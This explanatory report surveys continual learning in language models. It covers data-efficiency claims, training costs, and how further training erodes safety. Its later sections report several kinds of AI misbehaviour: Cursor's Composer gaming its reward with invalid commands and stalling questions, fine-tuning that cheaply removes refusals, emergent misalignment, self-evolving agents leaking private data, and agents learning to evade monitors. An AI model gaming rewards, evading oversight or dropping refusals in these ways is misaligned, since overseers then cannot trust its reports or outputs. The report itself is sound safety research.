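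Shenfeld and colleagues tested self-distillation in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). Models trained this way learned new tasks better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning and forgot less, and one model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. Hou and colleagues also see training on a model's own outputs as a promising way to limit forgetting. However, self-distillation can only teach what the model can do when given a demonstration, so it doesn't help if the model can't follow the demonstration.

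### Keeping the ability to learn

The loss of plasticity needs a separate remedy. In one of Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a network learned 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It classified 89% of pictures correctly on an early task but only 77% on the last. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because the researchers tested the network on each task right after training it on that task.

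Continual backpropagation decides which units to renew from a running score for each one:

utility = |unit's output| × Σ |outgoing weights|

A unit with a typical output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.02 and −0.04 has a utility of 0.03. Another, with a typical output of 0.2 and outgoing weights of 1 and 2, has a utility of 0.6. The algorithm replaces units with very low utility at a slow, steady rate, giving them new random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the new units don't disturb the output at first, and protects them from replacement until they have had time to become useful.

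Continual backpropagation maintained the network's ability to learn over thousands of tasks. It doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, since gradient descent can still overwrite useful units. A system meant to run for years would have to combine it with some form of consolidation. The two conflict, because consolidation penalties make weights harder to change, while continual backpropagation keeps reinitializing some of them.

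### Cursor's coding models

Cursor's Tab model, which the company updates from its users' behaviour, guesses a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains it. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

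0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless p is above 25%.

The gradient estimate is valid only for suggestions that came from the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw far fewer unwanted ones.

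Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests. It releases the new version only if the tests show no serious decline. Cursor trains on real users mainly because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving Composer instructions.

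The improvements were small. In a test on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Small gains could add up over many updates, but Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates produced these figures or give any measure of what the model forgot.

Cursor is more open about how Composer gamed its reward. Cursor originally excluded from training any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Presumably, training made failures with valid commands less common but did not discourage invalid commands, so invalid commands replaced them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

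In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The Tab model similarly earns 0 when it makes no suggestion, but Cursor had set its rewards so that a suggestion was worth the risk if it was likely enough to succeed. Composer's reward had no such threshold, and its rate of editing would have kept falling sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the formula.

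Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make gaming easier to catch, since people who want their work done will complain. That is probably true of broken commands, but it is less convincing for flaws that users don't see, such as a subtle security hole in code that otherwise works. The user would be satisfied and the edit would stay in the codebase, so both published measures would count it as a success. A gradual loss of safety training would also go unnoticed unless the tests before each release cover it.

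Cursor's system is still the clearest evidence that a company can keep updating a shared model in daily use, though it doesn't solve Javed's problem of learning from a single stream of experience. Cursor is now exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These would have far fewer users to learn from, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that even with fresh data, the training signal is noisy and training requires large batches.

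## How much data and compute these methods need

A version of Composer for a single organisation would have to get more out of each example than Cursor's shared model does. Many researchers and companies say they have a data-efficient method or are building one. But "data-efficient" can refer to at least four quantities:

- the examples, documents or corrections that people supply for a new task
- the synthetic examples that a program or model makes from them
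- the computing needed to adapt the model
- the data that trained the base model, and any hypernetwork, beforehand

A method can use little of one and a lot of the others, as four of the methods from earlier sections show:

| Method | People supply | The system makes | Computing per task | Trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training on ARC | 2 to 7 solved pairs | Up to 250 exercises | 7 minutes on one A100 | Base model, further trained on synthetic puzzles |
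| Text-to-LoRA | One description | Nothing | Under a second | Base model, and a hypernetwork trained on 479 tasks |
| Microfitting | One document | 40 questions | 1.5 minutes on eight H100s | Base model and a document hypernetwork |
| TTT-Discover | A problem and a scoring program | Its own attempts | A few hundred dollars | Base model |

All four methods need very little from the person with the new task. The other columns list most of the data and compute required, and the requirement in the last column is easy to overlook because someone else has usually met it already.

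Microfitting starts from the Internalizer, a hypernetwork that took about 4,600 processor-hours to move to DeepSeek V4 Flash. Training then takes 0.2 processor-hours per document, excluding the time a model spends writing the practice questions. For a company with 1,000 documents, moving the hypernetwork would add 4.6 processor-hours per document, over twenty times as much as the training.

Ryan and colleagues found that a fresh adapter reaches similar accuracy without the hypernetwork, but generally needs five or six passes through the questions instead of one. If each pass takes the same amount of compute, the hypernetwork saves at most one processor-hour per document, so it must be used on roughly 5,000 documents to save as much compute as it took to build. That may be practical for Interval, which could share one hypernetwork among many customers. A company with only 1,000 documents would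 use less compute by training fresh adapters than by building its own hypernetwork.

The number of synthetic examples is also a poor guide, because some are much more useful than others. In another experiment, Ryan and colleagues kept the same ten documents and forty questions per document but changed the mix of questions. The adapters added 6.6 points with a broad mix, 15.4 with more questions of the kind the base model got wrong, and 22.2 with more of the kind that adapters could correct. The test questions changed in the same way, so each gain was measured on a different test.

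There is also some disagreement about whether synthetic practice should count as data. In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers AlphaZero, which trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest in a learned simulation, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games important for a comparison with people, because someone playing chess in their head isn't taking in new data at the same time. But he agrees that such tricks are valuable to anyone with a lot of computing power and little data, including many companies.

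For some tasks, the number of examples people supply matters most. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) compares a model that summarises documents with one that works as an employee. The summariser sees thousands of documents and can learn from feedback on them, while the employee model may get an instruction only once and have to follow it from then on. Baseten considers continual learning for narrow, fixed tasks "essentially solved", because a company can collect more data and retrain. It also argues that continued learning takes more resources as the range of things a model has to remember grows, which would favour specialists. That is plausible, but Baseten wants to sell the infrastructure for running thousands of specialised models, and it gives no measurements of this growth.

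### A hundredfold and a millionfold

Core Automation's target of models that need 100 times less data doesn't specify which data. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's article *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) attributes the figure to information circulating on social media. It compares the company's planned systems with today's large language models, so the figure is most naturally read as referring to all training data. If a current model trains on 20 trillion tokens, a hundredfold reduction would leave 200 billion. That would be a huge achievement, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of examples a customer has to supply for a new task.

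Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco startup founded in late 2025, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder. The company wants to close this gap, but the estimate doesn't measure its progress. The Decoder mentions new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, but doesn't describe a method.

The company's estimate probably compares the amount of language a person hears and reads with the amount of text a model trains on. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* calculates that a person takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, at about 2,000 words an hour, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as much language as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion uses a million times as much, which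 is close to the company's range.

The same calculation gave a smaller gap a few years ago. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimated that a well-read 20-year-old has encountered up to 400 million words, and a five-year-old who hears little speech about 6 million. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, on about a trillion. The ratio of tokens to words is about 1,250 for GPT-3 and the 20-year-old, and about 170,000 for Chinchilla and the child. The ratio has grown since then, mainly because developers have used more text. Current models are also much more capable than GPT-3, so a larger ratio doesn't mean that the learning algorithm has got worse.

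The ratio also leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel thinks that including it would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have received only 200 times as much data as a person. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a child's sensory data plausibly matches or exceeds the text that frontier models train on, which would remove the gap. Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, although they receive far less of this data. Their reply is strong because, although sensory experience surely helps people learn what words mean, most of it can't be necessary.

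Evolution is another possible explanation, since it shaped the structure a brain has at birth. Frank lists this among the leading candidates. Patel objects that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, most of which doesn't code for proteins, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. So the genome can't hold anything like a trained network. Evolution could still have found a good learning procedure, which is what a company like Flapping Airplanes would want to copy.

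People's prior knowledge clearly matters too. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) in which people normally finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that ladders, enemies and keys were no longer recognisable, players took more than twenty minutes. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how the physical world works.

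Byrnes accepts this about the teenager but denies that it closes the gap. He says no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that self-driving companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because that would have been far easier than what they did. The essay's author replies that there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, with about two years of varied driving experience, would learn to drive as well as a person. Nobody has run that experiment, so for now Byrnes has the stronger case.

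### Could larger models close the gap?

Larger models usually learn more from the same amount of text, and the human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, so one might expect size alone to explain much of the difference. Patel tests this idea with a formula from the Chinchilla research:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer divides a computing budget between N and D in the best way, the size term A/N^α is β/α, or 0.82, times the data term B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have a size term of zero. The data term could then be 1.82 times larger at the same loss, and the model would need

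1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

times less data. Patel rounds this to about ten. By this formula, size alone couldn't achieve even Core Automation's hundredfold reduction, let alone a millionfold one. The formula describes models of the usual design, though, so it sets no limit on what a different learning algorithm could do.

A more data-efficient algorithm might also need more computing. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most ways of closing the gap will require more computing in total than frontier systems use now. Aidan Smith, a co-founder of Flapping Airplanes, suspects that data-efficient models may turn out larger than current ones and doesn't know whether they will be cheaper to run, according to *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with two founders.

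According to the same summary, Smith says that current models are thousands of times less efficient than people at learning new tasks, and that a millionfold improvement in data efficiency would make customising a model a million times easier. The second claim confuses two of the four quantities, the text needed for pre-training and the examples needed for a new task. If a company now needs 1,000 examples to customise a model, a millionfold reduction would leave a thousandth of an example. The amount of pre-training text could fall that much, but the number of examples can't, because few tasks need a million to begin with.

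Investors have been enthusiastic about Flapping Airplanes anyway. Sequoia's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* says that further progress is limited by data rather than computing, but gives no measurement of the company's methods. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the company raised another $1 billion in October and has no product on sale. By then it was writing its own software for Nvidia's chips. Co-founder Asher Spector said that getting 10% more performance out of each chip would be very valuable, which is probably true, but it would save computing rather than data.

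In January the founders said they would release research soon. As of late October 2026, neither Flapping Airplanes nor Core Automation appears to have published a method or result that outsiders could use to check these numbers.

### Reading a fact and training on it

There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether a model learns more from information in its prompt or from training on the same information. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using invented facts so that the models couldn't already know the answers from pre-training. They gave a model the facts either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, then asked questions that required it to reverse a statement or draw a simple conclusion.

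Given the same information, models generally used the facts more flexibly when they read them in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on them. But fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relationship when it belonged to a larger structure of connected facts.

The training loss helps to explain why a model trained on a fact stated in one order may fail to recall it in the other. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Ilsa Brandt manages the Corvin depot." Training on it raises the probability of "the Corvin depot" after "Ilsa Brandt manages". But to answer "Who manages the Corvin depot?", the model must assign a high probability to "Ilsa Brandt" after a mention of the depot, and the loss contains no term for that. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to find it from either name.

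Combining facts creates a similar problem. If another document says that the Corvin depot closes on Fridays, a model with both documents in its prompt can work out that Brandt's depot is closed on Fridays. Training on each document separately doesn't require the model to make that connection. Ryan and colleagues cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li that distinguishes remembering facts from using them. A model may recall two facts correctly and still fail to compare them unless it writes out intermediate steps.

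Rewriting helps because it adds the missing terms to the loss. A program can turn Brandt's sentence into "The manager of the Corvin depot is Ilsa Brandt", and a model that reads both documents can write down the conclusion about Fridays. Lampinen and colleagues similarly had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt. They found that adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data made the fine-tuned model generalise better.

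In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues applied rewriting to a whole collection of documents. Their method, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and ideas in a document and has a language model write about how they relate to one another. A document with 10 of these items has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a short text can produce a lot of new material. They turned a collection of about 1.3 million tokens into 455 million and trained a model on the result. The model could then answer questions about the documents without access to them. Training on simple paraphrases helped much less. Combining EntiGraph training with document search worked better than search alone.

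This method is very efficient in terms of the number of documents people supplied. But another large model had to write synthetic text 350 times longer than the original, and the system then had to train on all of it. Some of what the trained model learned may also have come from the model that wrote the synthetic text.

The SEAL experiments and Song and colleagues' access-code tests from 2026 support the same conclusion, since brief training on the original text alone taught the models little. Plain text can still help, however. Ryan and colleagues report early results in which adding the documents and their summaries to the practice questions improved their adapters.

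Training can work better than prompting when the model needs to learn a skill. It did in Akyürek and colleagues' tests on BIG-Bench Hard, although the trained model also had the solved examples in its prompt. A reasonable rule is to leave facts in the prompt when they fit, and to train when the model has to do the same kind of task many times.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Training a specialist costs money once, and the saving comes a little at a time. If training costs T and each later query costs s less than it would without the specialist, the specialist pays for itself after

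n = T / s

queries. Take a cartridge that replaces a company report of 100,000 tokens. Training takes about half an hour on eight H100s, or four processor-hours. Assume that a processor costs $3 an hour and that reading the report in the prompt costs one cent each time. Then T is $12, s is $0.01, and the cartridge pays after 1,200 queries.

If the company replaces the report every three months, it needs about 13 questions a day to break even. A popular handbook might get that many, but most company documents won't.

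The saving may also be smaller if a server keeps the report's key-value cache instead of processing the report again. If this cuts the cost of reading to a tenth of a cent, the break-even point rises to 12,000 queries. The cartridge might still be the better choice for a busy server because it takes up much less memory.

A method that keeps the document in the prompt, such as microfitting, saves nothing on reading. It has to pay through better answers. If it raises accuracy by g and a right answer is worth v more than a wrong one, it pays after

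n = T / (g × v)

queries. At the same $3 an hour, microfitting's training costs about 59 cents per document. With forty questions per document, accuracy rose by 13.7 points, so g is 0.137. If a right answer is worth 50 cents more than a wrong one, each query gains almost 7 cents on average and the adapter pays after nine queries. If it is worth only one cent more, the adapter needs about 430.

These figures leave out the cost of the hypernetwork and of writing the practice questions. They also assume that the company couldn't get the same improvement more cheaply, for example with a better prompt.

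## What continued learning does to safety training and values

Even a useful specialist can be a bad idea if training it makes the model less safe. Before release, developers train a language model to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and respect people's privacy. Researchers call this alignment, and call a model that behaves badly misaligned. Alignment training adjusts the same weights that store the model's grammar, arithmetic and facts, rather than a separate safety module, so later training can undo it.

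In the two-weight network from the first section, suppose task A is refusing to explain how to make a bomb and task B is putting the right codes on invoices. The loss for B contains no term for refusals, so gradient descent will change the weights that refusals depend on whenever this helps with invoices. The company will then probably test the model on invoices, which won't show whether it still refuses to explain how to make a bomb.

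Models may also lose safety training more easily than other abilities. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites Ji and colleagues, who found that further training tends to pull models back towards what they learned in pre-training. Pre-training uses far more text than safety training, and most pre-training text contains no refusals.

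### Harmless examples and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on several data sets, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They used GPT-4 to rate how harmful the answers were.

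Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and it then followed nearly any harmful instruction. The training cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A company could screen its users' training data for harmful examples, so the researchers also wrote ten examples with no toxic content that taught models to put obedience first. Models trained on these also followed almost any harmful instruction.

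Even without an attacker, training on Alpaca or Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, weakened the models' safety too, though less. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A model that trains on thousands of examples of an assistant following instructions, with few or no refusals, might well learn to refuse less.

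Those models are from 2023, but newer ones have the same weakness. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment and found that safety, factual accuracy and controllability were often among the most vulnerable when a model trained on a new task. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest and fastest changes. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards caused much smaller ones, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that it causes less forgetting.

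### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, when asked for a philosophical thought, it might answer that AI should enslave humanity.

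In a post about the 2025 version, Betley, Tan and colleagues compare the insecure-code models with models trained on secure code, models trained to comply with harmful requests, and models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asks for it for educational purposes. None of these comparison models gave the misaligned answers, so neither the insecure code alone nor a loss of refusals can explain the effect. One possible explanation is that secretly harming a user is typical of a generally malicious character, and training on such examples makes the model act more like that character. Betley and colleagues say they don't fully understand the effect.

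*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts Giordani's view that emergent misalignment is mainly the erosion of existing alignment rather than the learning of new behaviour. If that is right, methods that prevent forgetting should help. But simple forgetting doesn't explain why training on only some kinds of code causes emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect varies a lot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code, and their rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.07% to only 0.68%. The rate doubled when he asked for answers in a structured data format. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions, so a short test could easily miss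 it.

Many companies might accidentally train a model on mistakes, though few would deliberately train one on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models trained on incorrect advice in several fields, with 6,000 user questions in each. All the wrong-advice data sets caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. This is a concern for a system that trains on its own answers, because majority votes and satisfied users are most likely to let subtle errors through. However, every answer in those data sets was wrong, while a system in use would normally train on a mixture of right and wrong answers.

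Mixing in good data may not solve the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave a model behaving well in general but badly in certain contexts. GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code gave the most misaligned answers when prompts looked like code templates. Such a model could therefore score well on a safety test of ordinary chat questions.

### Specialists and shared models

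Even a small specialist can be unsafe. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter has only 8,192 trainable numbers. Size still seems to matter somewhat, since Gulati and Raval found that misalignment grew steadily with adapter size in one agent that works with images and text.

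A company can simply delete a harmful specialist, and until then it affects only the requests that load it. But each specialist comes from its own narrow training run and needs its own safety test. Giving the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues to every specialist adapter in a library of 10,000 would produce 3.3 million answers to judge, not counting the merged combinations that some routers create.

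Behaviour that is right in a specialist's own field can also be wrong elsewhere. For example, a specialist should include a customer's member number on an insurance form, but not in a message to the customer's friend. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tested this by training models only on examples that were appropriate in their original setting. In a different setting, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. So a router that loads the wrong adapter can cause a safety failure as well as a wrong answer, and checking each training example separately won't prevent this.

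With a shared model, the company has only one set of weights to test after each update, but undoing any damage means going back to an earlier version and losing whatever the model has learned since.

### Agents that improve themselves

Qi's and Betley's teams chose their training data, but an agent that learns in use may change its model by training on data that it largely generates itself. Some agents also change their notes, tools and procedures. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested all four kinds of change in *Your Agent May Misevolve*.

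Absolute Zero is a self-training system in which one model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. All the versions tested became less safe, even though the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually over runs of 200 training steps, with a test every ten steps. A separate agent that had trained itself to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Some of the Absolute Zero models started from versions of Qwen that hadn't been trained as assistants, so they probably had less safety training to lose than a commercial chatbot would.

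An agent's memory can weaken its refusals without any further training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion weights, work through three rounds of software problems and write summaries of the strategies that had worked. With these summaries in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The summaries were about fixing software, so they presumably made the agent more likely to treat every request as a problem to solve.

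In another test, the researchers gave agents records of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. A medical agent whose records showed good ratings for reassuring people suggested deep breathing to a user who reported being shot. Leading models chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases with the records, and never without them. The researchers wrote these records themselves to make the shortcut tempting, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service, in which the agent built up its own memory. It behaved safely until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings.

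In the tool tests, each agent got an ordinary task, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar task with a security risk. The agents could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was insecure or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but that is the rate for the worst model.) The tests didn't measure how often agents would make the same mistakes if they wrote new code each time. The agents were also bad at noticing malicious code in software from the internet. The best model refused only 7.3% of the dangerous projects.

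The last test used a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work. The program found a procedure that writes three answers to a programming problem and selects the best. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% because the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

Simple remedies helped by widely different amounts. Telling an agent to check outside software for safety raised one model's refusal rate from 7.3% to 69%. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

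### Safety failures with unchanged weights

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABench* that comparisons like these don't show which failures the agent's own changes caused. Their benchmark pairs every self-changing agent with an identical one that can't change. Both work as personal assistants for a fictional woman, with access to 89 files of her personal data, including emails, bank records and health data. The weights stay fixed, but the self-changing agent may edit its standing instructions, its memory or its tools and skills after each task. It then stops changing, and both agents take the same safety tests.

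The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks. Das and colleagues ran them with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, for 720 safety tests in all. The agents that could change completed 47.2% of the test tasks but behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the safety tests. The agents that couldn't change completed 35.7% of the tasks and had no safety failures.

Those two failure rates exaggerate the difference. A program rewrote each test up to five times to find a version on which the changed agent failed and its unchanged twin didn't, so the zero is largely a result of how the tests were chosen. Counting every version the program tried gives a much better comparison. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither rate applies to everyday use, because the program was searching for failures.

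In one case, an agent working on insurance forms wrote itself a permanent rule to include full member numbers in all such documents. Its user later asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and explicitly asked it to include her member numbers and banking details. It sent him her insurance details, bank balance and account number. The rule probably contributed, since the unchanged agent kept the information private. Some people would say the agent did what she wanted, so the benchmark partly measures whether an assistant overrules its user.

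The risk depends on what the agent can edit:

| What the agent could change | Safety failures | Unresolved risks in its reasoning, before and after changes | Failures a monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 38.8% | 27.0% → 32.0% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 37.1% | 21.5% → 55.3% | 88.9% |
| Tools and skills | 55.8% | 34.9% → 52.6% | 54.8% |

The last two columns cover only Kimi, because Grok's reasoning is encrypted and GPT 5.6 Luna shows only summaries. Das and colleagues had another model label each risk in Kimi's written reasoning, such as an unsupported claim or a private detail, and record whether Kimi dealt with it before answering. A monitor based on these labels caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst with tools because the danger may not appear in the reasoning. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when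 told to, and an agent could use that tool without mentioning privacy.

### Three ways an agent's goals could change

The experiments mostly measure bad answers, but an agent's goals might also change over months of learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 sequence Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents, describes three ways this could happen.

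Developers lose control over how training generalises when a system keeps learning after release. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the tasks come from whatever jobs people give the agent, and many of those jobs reward bad habits. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours. In a small real example, Cursor's Composer learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail. An agent that learned to hide its failures could do the same in other work, much as training on insecure code affected models' answers to unrelated questions.

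The second is that an agent might revise its own objectives. The post draws on Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. An agent trained to be helpful, honest and harmless will face cases where these goals conflict, and might resolve them by ranking one goal above the others. If it stores that ranking, it can shape everything the agent does afterwards.

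This is the most speculative of the three. The post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about whether reflecting on goals would set this off. An agent can think about how to do a job without asking whether the job is worth doing. The post responds that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worthwhile, so the habit of questioning goals is likely to exist. That seems right, but dropping a subgoal is a much smaller change than abandoning honesty. The post also says that some such changes would be desirable, since people sometimes improve their values by thinking about them.

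The third is that values could spread between copies of an agent through shared memory or shared weight updates. One copy's bad conclusion would then reach all the others, just as a useful trick would. Alex Mallen, whom the post cites, argues that some values are especially likely to spread. A copy pursuing long-term influence has a reason to write notes that give later copies the same aim, while a copy trying only to finish its task does not. In an early parallel, chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the personas elsewhere. Text is riskier than weights here because an agent can copy a file much more easily than it can steal a model.

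### When safety training no longer comes last

Until now, developers have been able to do safety work last and then freeze the model. Continual learning removes this benefit, which the post calls the last-mover advantage. It also makes tests before release less informative. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) shows that even a harmless update can bring out unsafe behaviour that those tests missed.

Filtering the pre-training data is less useful when an agent keeps learning after release. Some developers leave out dangerous material, such as details about weapons, so that the model never learns it. The agent could still learn it later, and a malicious user could supply it in pieces that each look harmless. The agent might also learn how its own safeguards work.

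Monitoring by another model becomes harder for a similar reason. If the agent trains on outputs that a monitor has scored, and can see the scores, it may learn to write outputs that the monitor approves, whether or not they are safe. The post suggests skipping the training update whenever the monitor rejects an output. This would remove the most direct way for the agent to learn to evade the monitor, though harmful outputs that the monitor missed would still enter training.

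Stored memories could also make an agent easier to oversee if they are kept as ordinary text, because a person or a program can then read what the agent has concluded. One commenter on the post suggests that what an agent chooses to remember is probably better evidence of its values than what it says, because it is harder to fake. SEABench gives this some support, since the rule about insurance numbers was written in plain English in the agent's instruction file, where anyone could have found it before the message to the friend. The argument is weaker for an agent that knows people read its notes, and it doesn't apply to memories stored as weights.

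The same commenter hopes that a model and its overseer could learn together, so that the overseer stops falling for tricks the model has discovered. The commenter also points out that the post leaves out wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. The authors agree that continual learning makes wireheading more likely, but consider it less central than the other risks.

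They think the danger depends mainly on how far updates can take an agent from the version that developers tested, and on whether people can read the updates. They are cautiously optimistic about agents that learn through text and within limits. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents with unlimited, unreadable updates, but they expect open versions to appear and competition to tempt companies to offer them too. Cursor already sells an agent whose weights keep changing.

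### A thousand updates

Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour or values over many updates. A simple calculation shows why it worries people even when each update is almost certainly harmless. Suppose every update has a 0.1% chance of causing a harmful change that nobody notices. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such change in 1,000 updates is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

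At Cursor's fastest rate, a release every five hours, 1,000 updates would take about seven months.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the chances for different updates probably aren't independent. Later correction would reduce the danger. Suppose that after a harmful change, each update has a 1% chance of revealing and reversing it. There is still a 63% chance that a harmful change happens at some point, but the chance that the system is in a harmful state at any given moment levels off at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%.

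Selection can make harmful changes less likely or more likely. A company that rejects updates with poor safety scores removes some harmful changes but keeps those its tests can't detect. If the training reward favours a harmful habit, as when customers give high ratings for refunds they shouldn't have received, each update becomes more likely to strengthen it. Over 1,000 independent updates, raising the chance of a harmful change from 0.1% to 0.5% per update would raise the chance of at least one from 63% to more than 99%.

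The risk may also be concentrated in a few systems. If nine of ten companies have no risk and flawed training data gives the tenth a 1% chance of harm per update, the average is still 0.1%. But the chance that a randomly chosen company has at least one harmful change is now only 10%, while the company with flawed data can expect about ten such changes. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the training data determines whether alignment improves or declines. Updates that use the same source of data will therefore tend to change alignment in the same direction.

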